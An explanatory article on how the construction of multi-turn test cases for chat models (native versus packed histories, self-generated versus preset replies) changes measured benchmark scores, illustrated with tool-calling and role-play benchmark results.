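# Real multi-turn dialogue or history packed into one prompt: how the construction of test cases changes measured performance

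## How a dialogue test case is built and what can differ

A multi-turn benchmark is a collection of test conversations that researchers use to measure how well a chat model handles dialogue. A chat model is a language model that answers messages, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Qwen. MT-Bench, an early benchmark, came out in 2023 with 80 dialogues of two turns each, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. Many others followed, and *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), lists benchmarks that average from two to 43 turns per dialogue.

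Testers who want to score a reply late in a conversation can produce the earlier turns in several ways. Some let the model hold the conversation itself, message by message. Others give it a conversation in which a person or another model has already written the assistant's turns, or paste the whole exchange as text into a single message. The same model can score differently on the same task depending on the method, so a published multi-turn score is hard to interpret without knowing which method the testers used.

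### What the model reads

A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains how a conversation becomes such a sequence. The calling program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The role is "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for standing instructions, which usually come first. A rule called the chat template then turns the list into one token sequence, adding special markers that show where each message begins and ends and which role it has.

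Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes a simple template for Alibaba's Qwen models. Each message consists of a start marker, the role name, a line break, the content and an end marker. Both markers are control tokens, which are vocabulary entries that represent structure rather than text. Llama 3 uses different markers. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists two that enclose the role name and a third that ends the message. Markers can differ even between two models both descended from Mistral-7B, as a comparison by Hugging Face shows, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones would make either model perform drastically worse.

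For many models, the sequence ends with the opening of an empty assistant message, which the model then fills in. If the tester leaves this opening out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Templates can change the content of a conversation as well as its markers. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system message when the tester supplies none, while Qwen3's adds nothing, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains. Qwen3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its template deletes that reasoning from assistant messages that precede the latest genuine user message. Two testers who both say they kept the history may therefore have kept different amounts of it.

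The model retains nothing between calls. To get a reply to the third message, the calling program resends the first two messages and their replies along with it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* and OpenAI's *Conversation state* both describe requests as stateless in this sense. Both companies now also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that a developer sends only what is new. The history is still part of the model's input, however, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier tokens at every turn.

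The model has no separate record of what it wrote earlier. It receives a sequence of messages, some labeled with the assistant role, and whoever builds the test can put any text in those messages, including text the model never wrote. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude.

### One dialogue in five forms

A student choosing a laptop sends three messages. The first, u₁, is "I need a laptop for university." The second, u₂, is "Mostly for writing and some video editing, and I can spend 900 euros." The third, u₃, is "I carry it around all day, so it has to weigh under 1.5 kilos. Which one should I buy?" The tester wants to score the reply to u₃. Everything said before u₃ is the history.

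In **native format with self-generated history**, the tester passes separate user and assistant messages through the model's own chat template, and the tested model writes every reply. The tester sends u₁, and the model answers with a₁: "What will you use it for, and what is your budget?" The tester sends u₁, a₁ and u₂, and gets back a₂: "Then look at a 14-inch model for 880 euros, which weighs 1.3 kilos, or a faster 16-inch one for 850 euros, which weighs 2.1." A third call contains all five messages and produces the reply that counts. If M stands for one call to the model, the reply at turn t is

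aₜ = M(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

so each reply becomes part of the input for all the later ones. To see what the template makes of the third call, write U for the start marker plus the user's role name, A for the start marker plus the assistant's role name, and E for the end marker. Apart from line breaks and any system message, a Qwen model reads

`U u₁ E A a₁ E U u₂ E A a₂ E U u₃ E A`

and continues from the last A.

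**Native format with preset history** has the same layout and markers, but a person or another model wrote a₁ and a₂ before the test began, so they are constants and the tester makes a single call for a₃. Suppose the preset a₁ is "Most students are happy with a large screen", and a₂ is "Buy the 16-inch model for 850 euros; it is good for editing." The student's last message is the same as before, but the 16-inch machine is too heavy, so a good answer must now withdraw a recommendation that the tested model never made.

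*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical, financial and legal questions, calls a history that exists before the test a "static context" and one that the tested model builds up as it answers a "dynamic context". Other papers use different terms for preset replies. *RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a role-playing benchmark, calls a test with such replies "pseudo multi-turn". *MT-Eval* (2024) uses the term "gold context", and its gold replies are GPT-4 outputs that people had verified. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) provides a "golden context" for the first turn of six of its tasks, and the tested model starts answering at the second. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) uses both constructions, with two modes that fix the earlier replies for all models and four that use each model's own.

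A **packed history** puts the whole conversation into one user message as plain text. For the laptop case, the message might begin: "Here is a conversation between a customer and an assistant. The customer wrote that they needed a laptop for university", and so on, usually word for word, down to u₃ and an instruction to write the next reply. One string f(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃) replaces the list of messages, and the call becomes M(f(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)). The chat template still applies, but it finds only one message to wrap:

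`U f(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃) E A`

The packed prompt lacks the eight markers that showed who spoke in the history and where each message ended. Ordinary words or tags such as "customer" replace them, and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles these like any other text. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, call this layout the context template and contrast it with the native one. There is no standard f, so testers choose their own labels and closing instruction, and two packed versions of one dialogue can also differ from each other.

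The replies a₁ and a₂ in the packed string can come from any source. If another model wrote them, the packed case is a preset case in a different format. If the tested model wrote them, the tester had to run the earlier turns first to get them.

A **combined request** replaces the conversation with a single message that states everything the student wants: "I need a laptop for university, mostly for writing and some video editing. It can cost up to 900 euros and has to weigh under 1.5 kilos. Which one should I buy?" It contains no assistant replies, and the model has every requirement before it starts to answer.

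The **final message alone** is M(u₃). This makes a poor test in the laptop case because the budget is missing and "which one" refers to nothing. It works when the last message is a complete question. Chen and colleagues ensured this by starting from 801 standalone questions and adding one to four lead-in questions before each, so the same question can end a dialogue or be the whole test.

### Four variables that move together

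These five forms differ in up to four respects.

*Format* is how the history reaches the model, either as separate messages with markers or as text inside one message. *Authorship* is who wrote the assistant's earlier replies. Changing the author also changes the style, the mistakes and possibly the laptop recommended. *Timing* is when the user's information arrives relative to the assistant's replies. In the dialogue, the user gives the weight limit after the assistant has proposed something, whereas the combined request includes it from the start. *Length* is the number of tokens the model reads before the scored reply.

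Packing a history into one prompt does not change when information appears in the dialogue. The model receives the whole history at once in both the packed prompt and the final call in native format, and in both the weight limit comes after the assistant's proposals.

The table shows what changes between each pair of the five forms, assuming the packed history contains the same preset replies as the native version.

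| Comparison | Format | Authorship of earlier replies | Timing of information | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native self-generated / native preset | same | changes | same | changes with the length of the replies |
| Native preset / packed | changes | same | same | almost the same |
| Native self-generated / packed | changes | changes | same | changes with the length of the replies |
| Any form with a history / combined request | changes | no earlier replies remain | everything arrives at once | usually shorter |
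| Any form with a history / final message alone | changes | no earlier replies remain | earlier information is missing | shorter |
| Combined request / final message alone | same | none in either | earlier information is missing | shorter |

Only the second row comes close to isolating one variable, and even there a careless tester can change another. If the packed text includes the model's earlier reasoning and the native template deletes it, the two inputs differ in content as well as format. The next cleanest comparison keeps the native format and replaces the model's own replies with preset ones, but some authors write longer replies than others, so the length of the history tends to change with authorship.

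The most common comparison, between a dialogue and a single prompt, is also the one that changes the most things at once. Suppose a model picks a suitable laptop when given the single prompt and an unsuitable one in the dialogue. It may have stuck with its own earlier suggestion, or overlooked a budget mentioned two messages before. The length or layout of the history could also be the cause. A tester cannot separate these explanations with two scores alone, and would have to add intermediate cases that change fewer things at once.

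### Where the user's messages come from

The five forms do not specify who plays the student. The messages may come from a scripted user, which means they were fixed before the test and do not react to the model's replies. They may also come from a simulated user, a second language model that reads the conversation and responds to it, or from a person typing.

Scripts are common even in tests where the model writes all its own replies. Xiang and colleagues had a language model generate all the user's lines in advance, and the dynamic context of Chen and colleagues also uses a fixed list of questions. A script can't adapt when the tested model does something unexpected. If the model answers u₁ by asking about screen size, u₂ is still about the budget. If its second reply names only one laptop, the student still asks "which one". The test therefore partly measures how well the model copes with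 user turns that ignore its replies.

A simulated user can respond to what the tested model says, but it adds another source of variation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) use a small model that knows the full request and chooses which piece of it fits best at each point. Because that choice depends on the tested model's last reply, two models may receive the same facts in a different order, so test cases differ in when the facts arrive as well as in who wrote the turns. In a study of role-playing, *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a general-purpose model acting as the user tends to write in a conspicuously literary style, which influences the tested model's replies. They therefore trained a separate simulator on the chat history of each of five real people.

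Real users produce the most natural conversations, but Laban and colleagues note that studies with them are hard to scale and reproduce. What users type varies from person to person, and even the same person's wording varies between attempts.

When a test case has a preset history, the user's earlier messages must be fixed as well as the assistant's, because that part of the conversation comes before the tested model's first reply.

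### Why testers use preset and packed histories

The plainest reason to use a preset or packed case is that it takes less computation. Suppose that every message is L tokens long. At turn t of a self-generated dialogue, the model reads t user messages and t − 1 replies, or (2t − 1)L tokens, for a total of n²L over n turns. A preset or packed case takes one call, in which the model reads (2n − 1)L tokens. The difference is small for the laptop dialogue, 9L against 5L, but for a dialogue of 20 turns it is 400L against 39L. The 20 calls of the self-generated dialogue also have to run one after another, because each needs the reply before it. A tester who scores every turn of a preset dialogue also needs one call per turn, but can run them all at the same time.

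Simulated users require additional model calls. In their main evaluation, Zhu and colleagues tested 16 models with five simulated users and ten characters, running each combination twice, for a total of 1,600 complete conversations.

Preset and packed cases are also easier to reproduce. Chat models usually generate text with some randomness, so a self-generated history can differ between runs, and a change in one reply changes the input for every later reply. With a fixed history, the input to the scored call is the same every time and only the last reply can vary.

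The third advantage is that every model gets the same conversation. If one model recommends the light laptop and another the heavy one, the difference cannot come from an earlier exchange that went better for one of them. Some tests are hard to run any other way. To test whether a model corrects an error in an earlier reply, the tester needs a reply that contains an error, and a good model may not produce one.

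Researchers disagree about whether giving every model the same history makes for a fair comparison. Zhu and colleagues write that the practice "may appear fair" but mixes a model's own ability with the influence of someone else's text. Such a test measures Q(c | H), the quality of candidate c given a history H, and a different H could give a different result. Chen and colleagues agree, and prefer self-generated histories because these better reflect how a model behaves over several turns. The objection is sound if the score is supposed to describe whole conversations, because bad advice at the second turn should then lower a model's score at the third, and in a preset test it never does. The objection is weaker if the tester only wants to know how models continue from a particular point, since H is then part of the question.

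### Names that mislead

The same word can refer to different constructions in this literature. "Concatenated" has at least three meanings. Chen and colleagues' "concatenated history" is a packed history, with all the turns in one long prompt. Laban and colleagues' CONCAT condition is a combined request, a bulleted list of the user's requirements with no assistant replies. Xiang and colleagues use "concatenating" for joining several short dialogues into a long one, which the model then goes through in native format. Their "single dialogue block" is one of those short dialogues, of about five to ten rounds, tested by itself, and not a packed history.

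The word "context" is also ambiguous. A "context template" packs the history into one prompt. A "gold context" supplies preset replies, and the history may or may not be packed. In a "dynamic context", the assistant's replies are generated during the test, but the user's turns may still be scripted.

"Single-turn" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because many papers report a drop from single-turn to multi-turn performance but define single-turn differently. For Chen and colleagues, the single-turn case is the final question alone, and the dialogue adds earlier questions and answers before it. For Laban and colleagues, it is the complete request in one message, and the dialogue spreads the same information over several messages. A drop in Chen and colleagues' comparison therefore means that the added material interfered with the model's answer, while a drop in Laban and colleagues'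 means that the model coped badly with information arriving in pieces.

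## Tool-calling tests: separate messages or one packed message

Liu and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of packing in a tool-calling test. Three small Qwen models scored about 6 to 8% higher with the history in native format than with it packed into one message.

In tool calling, or function calling, a language model uses outside software. The tester gives the model a list of functions, such as one that moves a file and one that posts a message. The model can then call a function by writing its name and the values to pass to it. A program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the result before continuing. One turn can therefore contain several calls, and the model rereads the whole history before each one.

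### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a conversation

Liu and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and Yan describe it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. They found that leading models do very well on single-turn calls but still struggle with memory and long sequences of decisions.

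The benchmark's multi-turn category covers those harder cases. Its core is 200 human-curated tasks, typically three to ten turns long, according to *RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for such tasks. The tools include a simulated Linux file system, a mock social network, mathematical functions and a support-ticket system. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists vehicle control, trading and travel booking, and describes harder variants of the tasks. In some, the user leaves out a detail that the model has to ask for. In others, no available function can do what the user wants, or the conversation is much longer and denser.

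In the first turn of such a task, the user might ask the model to create a folder called "invoices" and move a file into it. In the second turn the user asks which line of the file mentions a deposit, and in the third the user asks for a support ticket that quotes the line. BFCL fixes the user's messages in advance, and the tested model writes all the calls and replies.

Scoring depends mainly on what the calls did. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit that can run BFCL, the evaluator checks the state of the simulated system at the end of each turn. In the example, it would check whether the file is in the right folder and whether the ticket exists. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on making tool-using models faster, describes the official verdict as based on the final state and the responses. A task counts as solved or unsolved, with no partial credit.

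### The two layouts

The notation from the laptop example needs three more symbols: r for the model's reasoning, c for a tool call and o for the tool's output. As before, U and A open a user or assistant message, and E ends it. Suppose the model made one call in the first turn and the user has just sent the second message. Apart from the system message, the native prompt is

`U u₁ E A r₁ c₁ E U o₁ E A a₁ E U u₂ E A`

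The tool's output stands between user markers here because the template in the paper puts it there. The packed prompt is

`U f(u₁, r₁, c₁, o₁, a₁, u₂) E A`

In this version, f writes a heading for the dialogue history and then puts the messages between plain-text tags, such as "user" and "assistant". The words of the conversation are the same in both versions.

In an ordinary chat test, a tester who packs the history does so once per scored reply. In a tool-calling test, the program has to pack it again before every tool call, even within a turn. After the first tool result, a model in native format sees its own call in an assistant message, followed by the result. With a packed history, the call is part of the user's text, so the model appears to be writing its first reply.

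### How large the gain is

Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random choices a model makes when generating text. They report the gain of about 6 to 8% for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the chart's caption lists only two models.

Their wording leaves open whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the packed score. The difference matters because the scores are low. Qwen3-4B solves 22.7% of the multi-turn tasks in native format, with the benchmark's default system prompt and all earlier reasoning kept. If native format adds 6 to 8 percentage points, the packed score would be roughly 15 to 17%, and the model would solve between a quarter and a third fewer tasks when the history is packed. If the gain is relative, the packed score would be about 21%, less than two points below the native score.

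Liu and colleagues probably mean percentage points. They describe the variation between seeds in the same style, as a deviation of up to about 3%, and they report a spread of ±0.9 for this model's score of 22.7. If the 3% were relative, the largest deviation from that score would be about 0.7, which is smaller than the reported spread.

### What else changed with the layout

The most obvious confound is earlier reasoning, which Qwen3's standard template deletes from a native history. Both layouts in the paper's diagram include the reasoning text, which suggests that Liu and colleagues kept it in both. Even if the native version did lose some reasoning, this probably wouldn't explain its better performance, because the same paper found that Qwen3 models do better when the context includes their earlier reasoning, so the loss would have hurt the native format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does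 not normally write a separate block of reasoning, also did better in native format.

The two histories can also diverge in content, and this second difference is harder to remove because the tested model writes its own calls in both conditions. If it opens the wrong folder with a packed history and the right one in native format, every later prompt differs in content as well as layout. The 6 to 8% is therefore the effect of using one layout for a whole task, not its effect on a single decision. To measure the effect on a single decision, a tester could record a run, stop it before each call, and present the recorded history in both layouts, so that only the format varies.

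Packing replaces the control tokens with ordinary tags, attributes the model's words to the user, and can change how the tokenizer divides the text. The article *agentic rl token in token out done right* explains that several token sequences can stand for the same string, so a program that converts a model's output to text and back may not recover the original tokens. This can also happen in native format, but there the control tokens always separate messages. In a packed history, the tokenizer can merge the characters of a tag with the text beside them.

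Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to formatting and tokenization in general, but their experiment cannot show which part matters most. A plausible explanation is that chat models handle the native format better because they learned to make tool calls from conversations in that format. Alternatively, a model that sees its earlier calls inside "assistant" tags may copy the tags into its next call, and the benchmark's program may then fail to read an otherwise correct call. Counting the unreadable calls in each condition would help distinguish these explanations.

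### How a small difference grows

A multi-turn task gives a model many chances to fail. Suppose a task needs n correct calls and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it solves the task is then

P(success) = pⁿ

With ten calls, a success rate of 22.7% corresponds to a per-call success rate p of about 86.2%. If packing lowers the success rate for the whole task by seven points to 15.7%, p falls to about 83.1%, so a difference of about three points per call becomes seven points over the whole task.

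Real calls depend on one another. In the invoice example, a model that moves the file to the wrong folder may search the wrong place in the second turn and quote the wrong line in the third. But tools return error messages, and a model that reads them can sometimes correct the mistake. Errors may therefore accumulate faster or more slowly than the formula predicts, depending on the task.

The variation between seeds fits this account. Liu and colleagues ran five Qwen and Llama models with ten seeds each and found that single-turn scores hardly changed, while multi-turn scores deviated by up to about 3%. They attribute this to small early differences that change the rest of the conversation. A change of layout could work in the same way, but it would shift the model in the same direction every time, so averaging over seeds would not remove the effect.

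### Other choices that move the score

The same study measured three more choices that papers often leave out of their descriptions.

| What the tester changes | Models | Effect on the BFCL multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | five Qwen and Llama models | up to about 3% either way |
| Keeping earlier reasoning | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | about 2 to 5% higher |
| Native format instead of a packed history | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about 6 to 8% higher |
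| A stronger system prompt | Qwen3-4B | from 22.7% to 37.2% |

The system prompt had by far the largest effect. Liu and colleagues rewrote the default prompt by hand and added four instructions telling the model to stop once it has done what the user asked, check each tool's description, break complex requests into steps, and read error messages before trying again.

The new prompt was about twice as long as the default one, but length alone clearly didn't explain the improvement. In single runs with Qwen3-4B, the default prompt scored 22.9%, and the same prompt written out twice scored 23.6%. With only the first two new instructions, the model scored 36.0%, and with all four it scored 37.5%.

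The rewritten prompt changed the output format as well as the advice. The default prompt specifies a bracketed list of calls with no other text, while the new one specifies structured data objects between tags, which is also how Qwen's own template writes tool calls. Part of the jump may therefore be another format effect. Liu and colleagues did not test the advice and the new syntax separately.

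These effects are all large compared with the differences that papers and leaderboards report. Liu and colleagues list BFCL multi-turn scores of 38.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 33.9% for xAI's Grok 4, a gap of five points. Their own training method raised Qwen3-4B's score by 2.2 points, from 37.2% with the stronger prompt to 39.4%. If the layout effect is in percentage points, a team that tested its new model in native format and its baseline with a packed history could report a gain about three times as large without any training.

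### Packed histories in training

The packed layout in this experiment came from an earlier paper, *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025). *ToolRL* used it to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from a score for each. The paper's lead author, Cheng Qian, also co-wrote the later comparison.

To score each decision separately, Qian and colleagues split every recorded conversation into single steps. They put everything that came before a step into one user message, including the earlier reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and the model wrote only the next step. This makes training simpler because every example has one prompt and one answer.

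The paper is less specific about testing. It describes the untrained baseline as "evaluated using the same prompts", which suggests that the tests also used the packed layout but does not show how the authors built BFCL's multi-turn cases. On those cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 4.25% before training and 18.12% after.

The layout of the test affects how much of that improvement reflects skill at using tools. If both models read packed histories, the trained one had already practised with that layout on 4,000 examples, over 15 passes through the data, and the untrained one had not. The later comparison found that the same untrained model does better in native format. If the gain of 6 to 8% is in percentage points and carries over to this setup, the untrained model would have scored between 10 and 12% in native format, and roughly half of the improvement would disappear. This estimate is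 rough because the two studies used different prompts and the trained model might also do better in native format.

If the tests used native format instead, the trained model would have been tested on a layout it was not trained on, and the 18.12% figure could understate what it had learned. Testing both models in both layouts would show which of these happened.

Practice with packed histories can't explain all of the training's gains. The same model also improved from 53.51% to 74.9% on BFCL's single-turn questions from real users, which have no history to pack. Other models gained much less on the multi-turn tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 1.00% to 3.75% and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0.00% to 1.37%, so familiarity with the layout was not enough to solve the tasks.

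### Larger and newer models

The three models in the layout comparison come from one developer and have at most about eight billion parameters. Liu and colleagues included Llama models when they measured the effect of the seed but not when they compared layouts. Their result may not apply to much larger models or to models trained on different data.

A related experiment suggests that sensitivity to layout differs a lot between models. *When Context Changes* (2026) used dialogues in which a user changes a preference, for example from visual learning to reading, and later mentions the old preference as something from the past. Moving this mention closer to the final question, without rewording any message, raised the share of cases in which Qwen2.5-7B gave the outdated preference from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave it in either arrangement. The experiment did not test packing, but it is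 a reason not to assume that a large model will react as a small Qwen model does.

Older findings may also not hold for newer models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had become significantly weaker. The effects that disappeared were mostly mistakes that newer models no longer make. If packing hurts performance because the model loses track of who said what, newer models may no longer have this problem.

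The layout can still affect a strong model's score, though, because small drops in per-call accuracy compound over long tasks. By the formula above, a model that gets 99% of its calls right solves about 90% of ten-call tasks. If packing lowers its per-call accuracy to 98%, it solves about 82%.

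## RMTBench: role-play with the model's own replies or another model's

In the tool-calling comparison, the tested model wrote its own calls and replies in both layouts. RMTBench, the role-playing benchmark, instead varies who wrote the earlier replies. Xiang and colleagues ran the same dialogues once with each model's own replies and once with replies by OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. With ChatGPT-4o's replies in the history, five models scored about four points higher on average on a 100-point scale, and two of them swapped places in the English ranking.

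### The dialogues and the scoring

In role-play, a model receives a description of a character and answers as that character. RMTBench tests models on 80 characters in English and Chinese. They include celebrities, figures from fiction and invented characters, some of whom have only a few traits and no name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the user's lines, and human inspectors replaced the poor ones, for a total of 8,156 user messages.

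The messages belong to dialogue blocks of about five to ten turns, each built around something a user might want. In some blocks the user asks about the character's life or asks a character such as Socrates for advice. In others the user tries to make the character admit to being an AI, or sends five increasingly offensive messages. Other blocks test whether the model remembers the user's preferences. For example, a user choosing between Finland, Australia and Egypt for an August trip mentions a dislike of heat and a bad experience in Melbourne, then asks where to go. The expected answer is Finland.

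Xiang and colleagues made two long dialogues per character, each by joining four randomly chosen blocks for that character. If each character has two in each language, the long dialogues average about 25 turns.

The judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is also one of the tested models. It scores every reply from 1 to 5 on emotional expression, emotional comprehension, plot advancement and character understanding. It judges security (handling unsafe requests safely), character maintenance (not revealing that the character is an AI) and user preference awareness with a yes or no, and only in the blocks designed to test them. Xiang and colleagues convert all scores to a 100-point scale and average the seven dimensions with equal weight.

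### Three versions of the test

The main test uses self-generated history. In the "pseudo multi-turn" version, ChatGPT-4o's replies g₁, g₂ and so on take the place of the model's own:

aₜ = M(u₁, g₁, …, uₜ₋₁, gₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The judge scores aₜ in both versions, but in the preset version aₜ never enters a later prompt. Both versions use the same user messages, which Claude wrote before any replies existed, so the messages fit ChatGPT-4o's replies no better than any other model's. The first turn has no history, so the two versions are identical there.

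The third version tests each dialogue block by itself, again with the model's own replies.

Xiang and colleagues do not report how long the replies were, so the first two versions may differ in length as well as authorship. They also do not say whether they passed the preset history as separate messages or packed it into one. If they packed it into one, the format could account for part of the difference.

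### What preset replies did to the scores

Xiang and colleagues report an average benefit of 4 points from the preset history. The figures below are averages of the per-dimension scores in their appendix, and the gains are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Model | English, own replies | English, preset | Gain | Chinese, own replies | Chinese, preset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
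| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 78.3 | 1.4 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 73.5 | 1.7 | 66.6 | 74.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 76.4 | 8.1 | 75.3 | 79.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 72.7 | 6.9 | 69.2 | 75.8 | 6.6 |

The average gain is 4.0 points in English and 4.4 in Chinese, but it varies widely between models. In English, Llama-3.1-8B beats Qwen2.5-72B by 3.4 points when the dialogue history contains each model's own replies, but loses by 2.9 when it contains ChatGPT-4o's. Someone choosing between the two for an English role-playing app would therefore pick a different model depending on how the test was built. In Chinese, the ranking of the five models stays the same.

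The preset version also narrows the gap between the best and worst scores of the five models, from 12.3 to 7.4 points in English and from 15.8 to 8.6 in Chinese.

Xiang and colleagues report that the inflation was particularly evident in small models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. That holds in Chinese, where these two gain most. In English, a model with 72 billion parameters gains most, and Llama-3.1-8B gains less than Claude. The pooled results for both languages support the claim only partly, because Qwen2.5-7B gains the most at 6.8 points, but Qwen2.5-72B gains 5.9 and Llama-3.1-8B only 4.7.

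A model's score with its own replies predicts how much it gains better than its size does. In Chinese, models that start lower always gain more. In English, the two Qwen models start lowest and gain far more than the other three. This is partly expected, because a model near the top has less room to improve.

### Worked examples or fewer accumulated mistakes

Xiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the history serving as in-context examples. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a prompt that contains ten vivid, in-character replies makes an eleventh more likely. Such replies earn higher marks under the scoring rules. For instance, a reply that is not in the first person gets the lowest mark for emotional expression, and a model given ten first-person replies will probably write another. In English, Qwen2.5-72B's score for emotional expression rose from 68.3 to 84.4.

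But the preset version also removes the model's own replies, and with them its mistakes. If a model drops out of character at the third turn of a self-generated dialogue, that lapse stays in the prompt and may encourage more lapses. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested for this kind of effect in long tasks by inserting errors into a model's history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, although Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not.

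The two explanations predict different results on dimensions where a model already scored higher than ChatGPT-4o. If preset replies only prevented mistakes from accumulating, those scores should rise or stay the same. If models imitate what they read, the scores should fall towards ChatGPT-4o's level.

The five models, two languages and seven dimensions give 70 pairs of scores, each with one score from the main test and one with the preset history. In 13 pairs, the tested model scored higher than ChatGPT-4o in the main test, and the preset history lowered its score in nine of them. The score fell in only three of the other 57 pairs. This pattern supports the explanation that the models imitate the replies in the preset history.

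Security is the clearest case. In English, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 96.5 to 92.3 and Qwen2.5-72B from 98.0 to 93.8, while ChatGPT-4o scored 90.0. Each drop is about 17 more unsafe replies out of 400 (five sensitive messages for each of 80 characters). Qwen2.5-72B's security also fell in Chinese, from 97.0 to 93.5. Llama-3.1-8B started below ChatGPT-4o on security and improved in both languages. But its Chinese score for staying in character, which had been much higher than ChatGPT-4o's, fell from 85.8 to 79.0.

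English scores for preference awareness also fell for three models, by at most 4.3 points, but this dimension has only 320 questions per language, so a change of that size could easily be chance.

The security result is compatible with self-reinforcement, because good behavior can reinforce itself too. A Qwen model that has refused three offensive requests may be more likely to refuse a fourth, and the preset history removes those refusals. But the drops do contradict the idea that preset replies only protect a model from its own errors.

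Scores by turn support the same conclusion. With self-generated history throughout, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5 points lower in the last five turns of a 28-turn dialogue than in the first five, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 6.7 points lower. If accumulated mistakes caused these declines and preset replies prevented them, the two models should have gained about equally from the preset history, but Llama gained 2.3 points and Qwen 5.9, averaged over both languages.

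Plotting the preset gain by turn would be a more direct test. Worked examples should help as early as the second or third turn, while protection from accumulated mistakes should matter little at first and more later. Xiang and colleagues report preset scores only by dimension.

### Dialogue blocks tested separately

Models also scored higher when Xiang and colleagues tested the blocks one at a time. They suggest that performance degrades as dialogues get longer, especially for open-source models. But testing blocks separately also removes the jumps between unrelated blocks, where a user who has been asking Socrates for advice may suddenly start insulting him. It also removes any refusals or lapses left over from earlier blocks.

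The column headings in the published table of single-block scores seem to be in the wrong order. As printed, the table shows Qwen2.5-7B scoring 95.3 for plot advancement in English, up from 59.7 in the long dialogues. If the columns follow the order of the main results table, 95.3 is its security score, which was 96.5 in the long dialogues. ChatGPT-4o's figures also make sense only in that order. The averages are the same either way.

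| Model | English gain, single blocks | English gain, preset | Chinese gain, single blocks | Chinese gain, preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.6 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Compared with long dialogues with self-generated history, single blocks raised the five models' average score by 3.1 points in each language without changing the ranking in either. ChatGPT-4o scored 1.4 points lower on single blocks in English, which is consistent with the rise of about 4 points in its long-dialogue scores from the first five turns to the last five.

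Length alone can't explain why models do worse in long dialogues. The preset dialogues have just as many turns and the same jumps between blocks, yet models scored higher on them, on average, than on the short ones. So the text of the earlier replies must matter too, unless ChatGPT-4o's good examples more than made up for any drop in scores caused by length.

With the headings corrected, the dimension scores suggest that both explanations of the gain from preset replies are partly right. Qwen2.5-72B's English score for staying in character rose from 68.5 in long dialogues to 85.0 in single blocks, slightly above the 81.5 it reached with ChatGPT-4o's preset replies, so a short dialogue with its own replies was enough to fix most of that problem. Its score for emotional expression rose only from 68.3 to 74.5 in single blocks, compared with 84.4 with the preset replies, so most of that improvement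 seems to need ChatGPT-4o's examples. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern in English.

The results on the preference questions also suggest that a dialogue can interfere with performance. While building the questions, Xiang and colleagues checked that Qwen2.5-72B could identify the preference from the user's messages and the question alone, without any assistant replies. In the long dialogues, the same model gave the expected answer only 35% of the time in English and 34% in Chinese. These figures rose to 40% and 38% with single blocks, and to 42% and 43% with preset replies. The question may well have been worded more directly in the check than in the role-play, so the dialogue may not explain the whole gap.

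### The judge and the scripted user

The judge's instructions contain the user's latest message, the reply and usually the character's profile, but not the earlier dialogue. The judge therefore can't give a mediocre reply extra credit because the replies before it were excellent. But it also can't detect when a model recycles phrases from ChatGPT-4o's last few replies, which would bore a real user.

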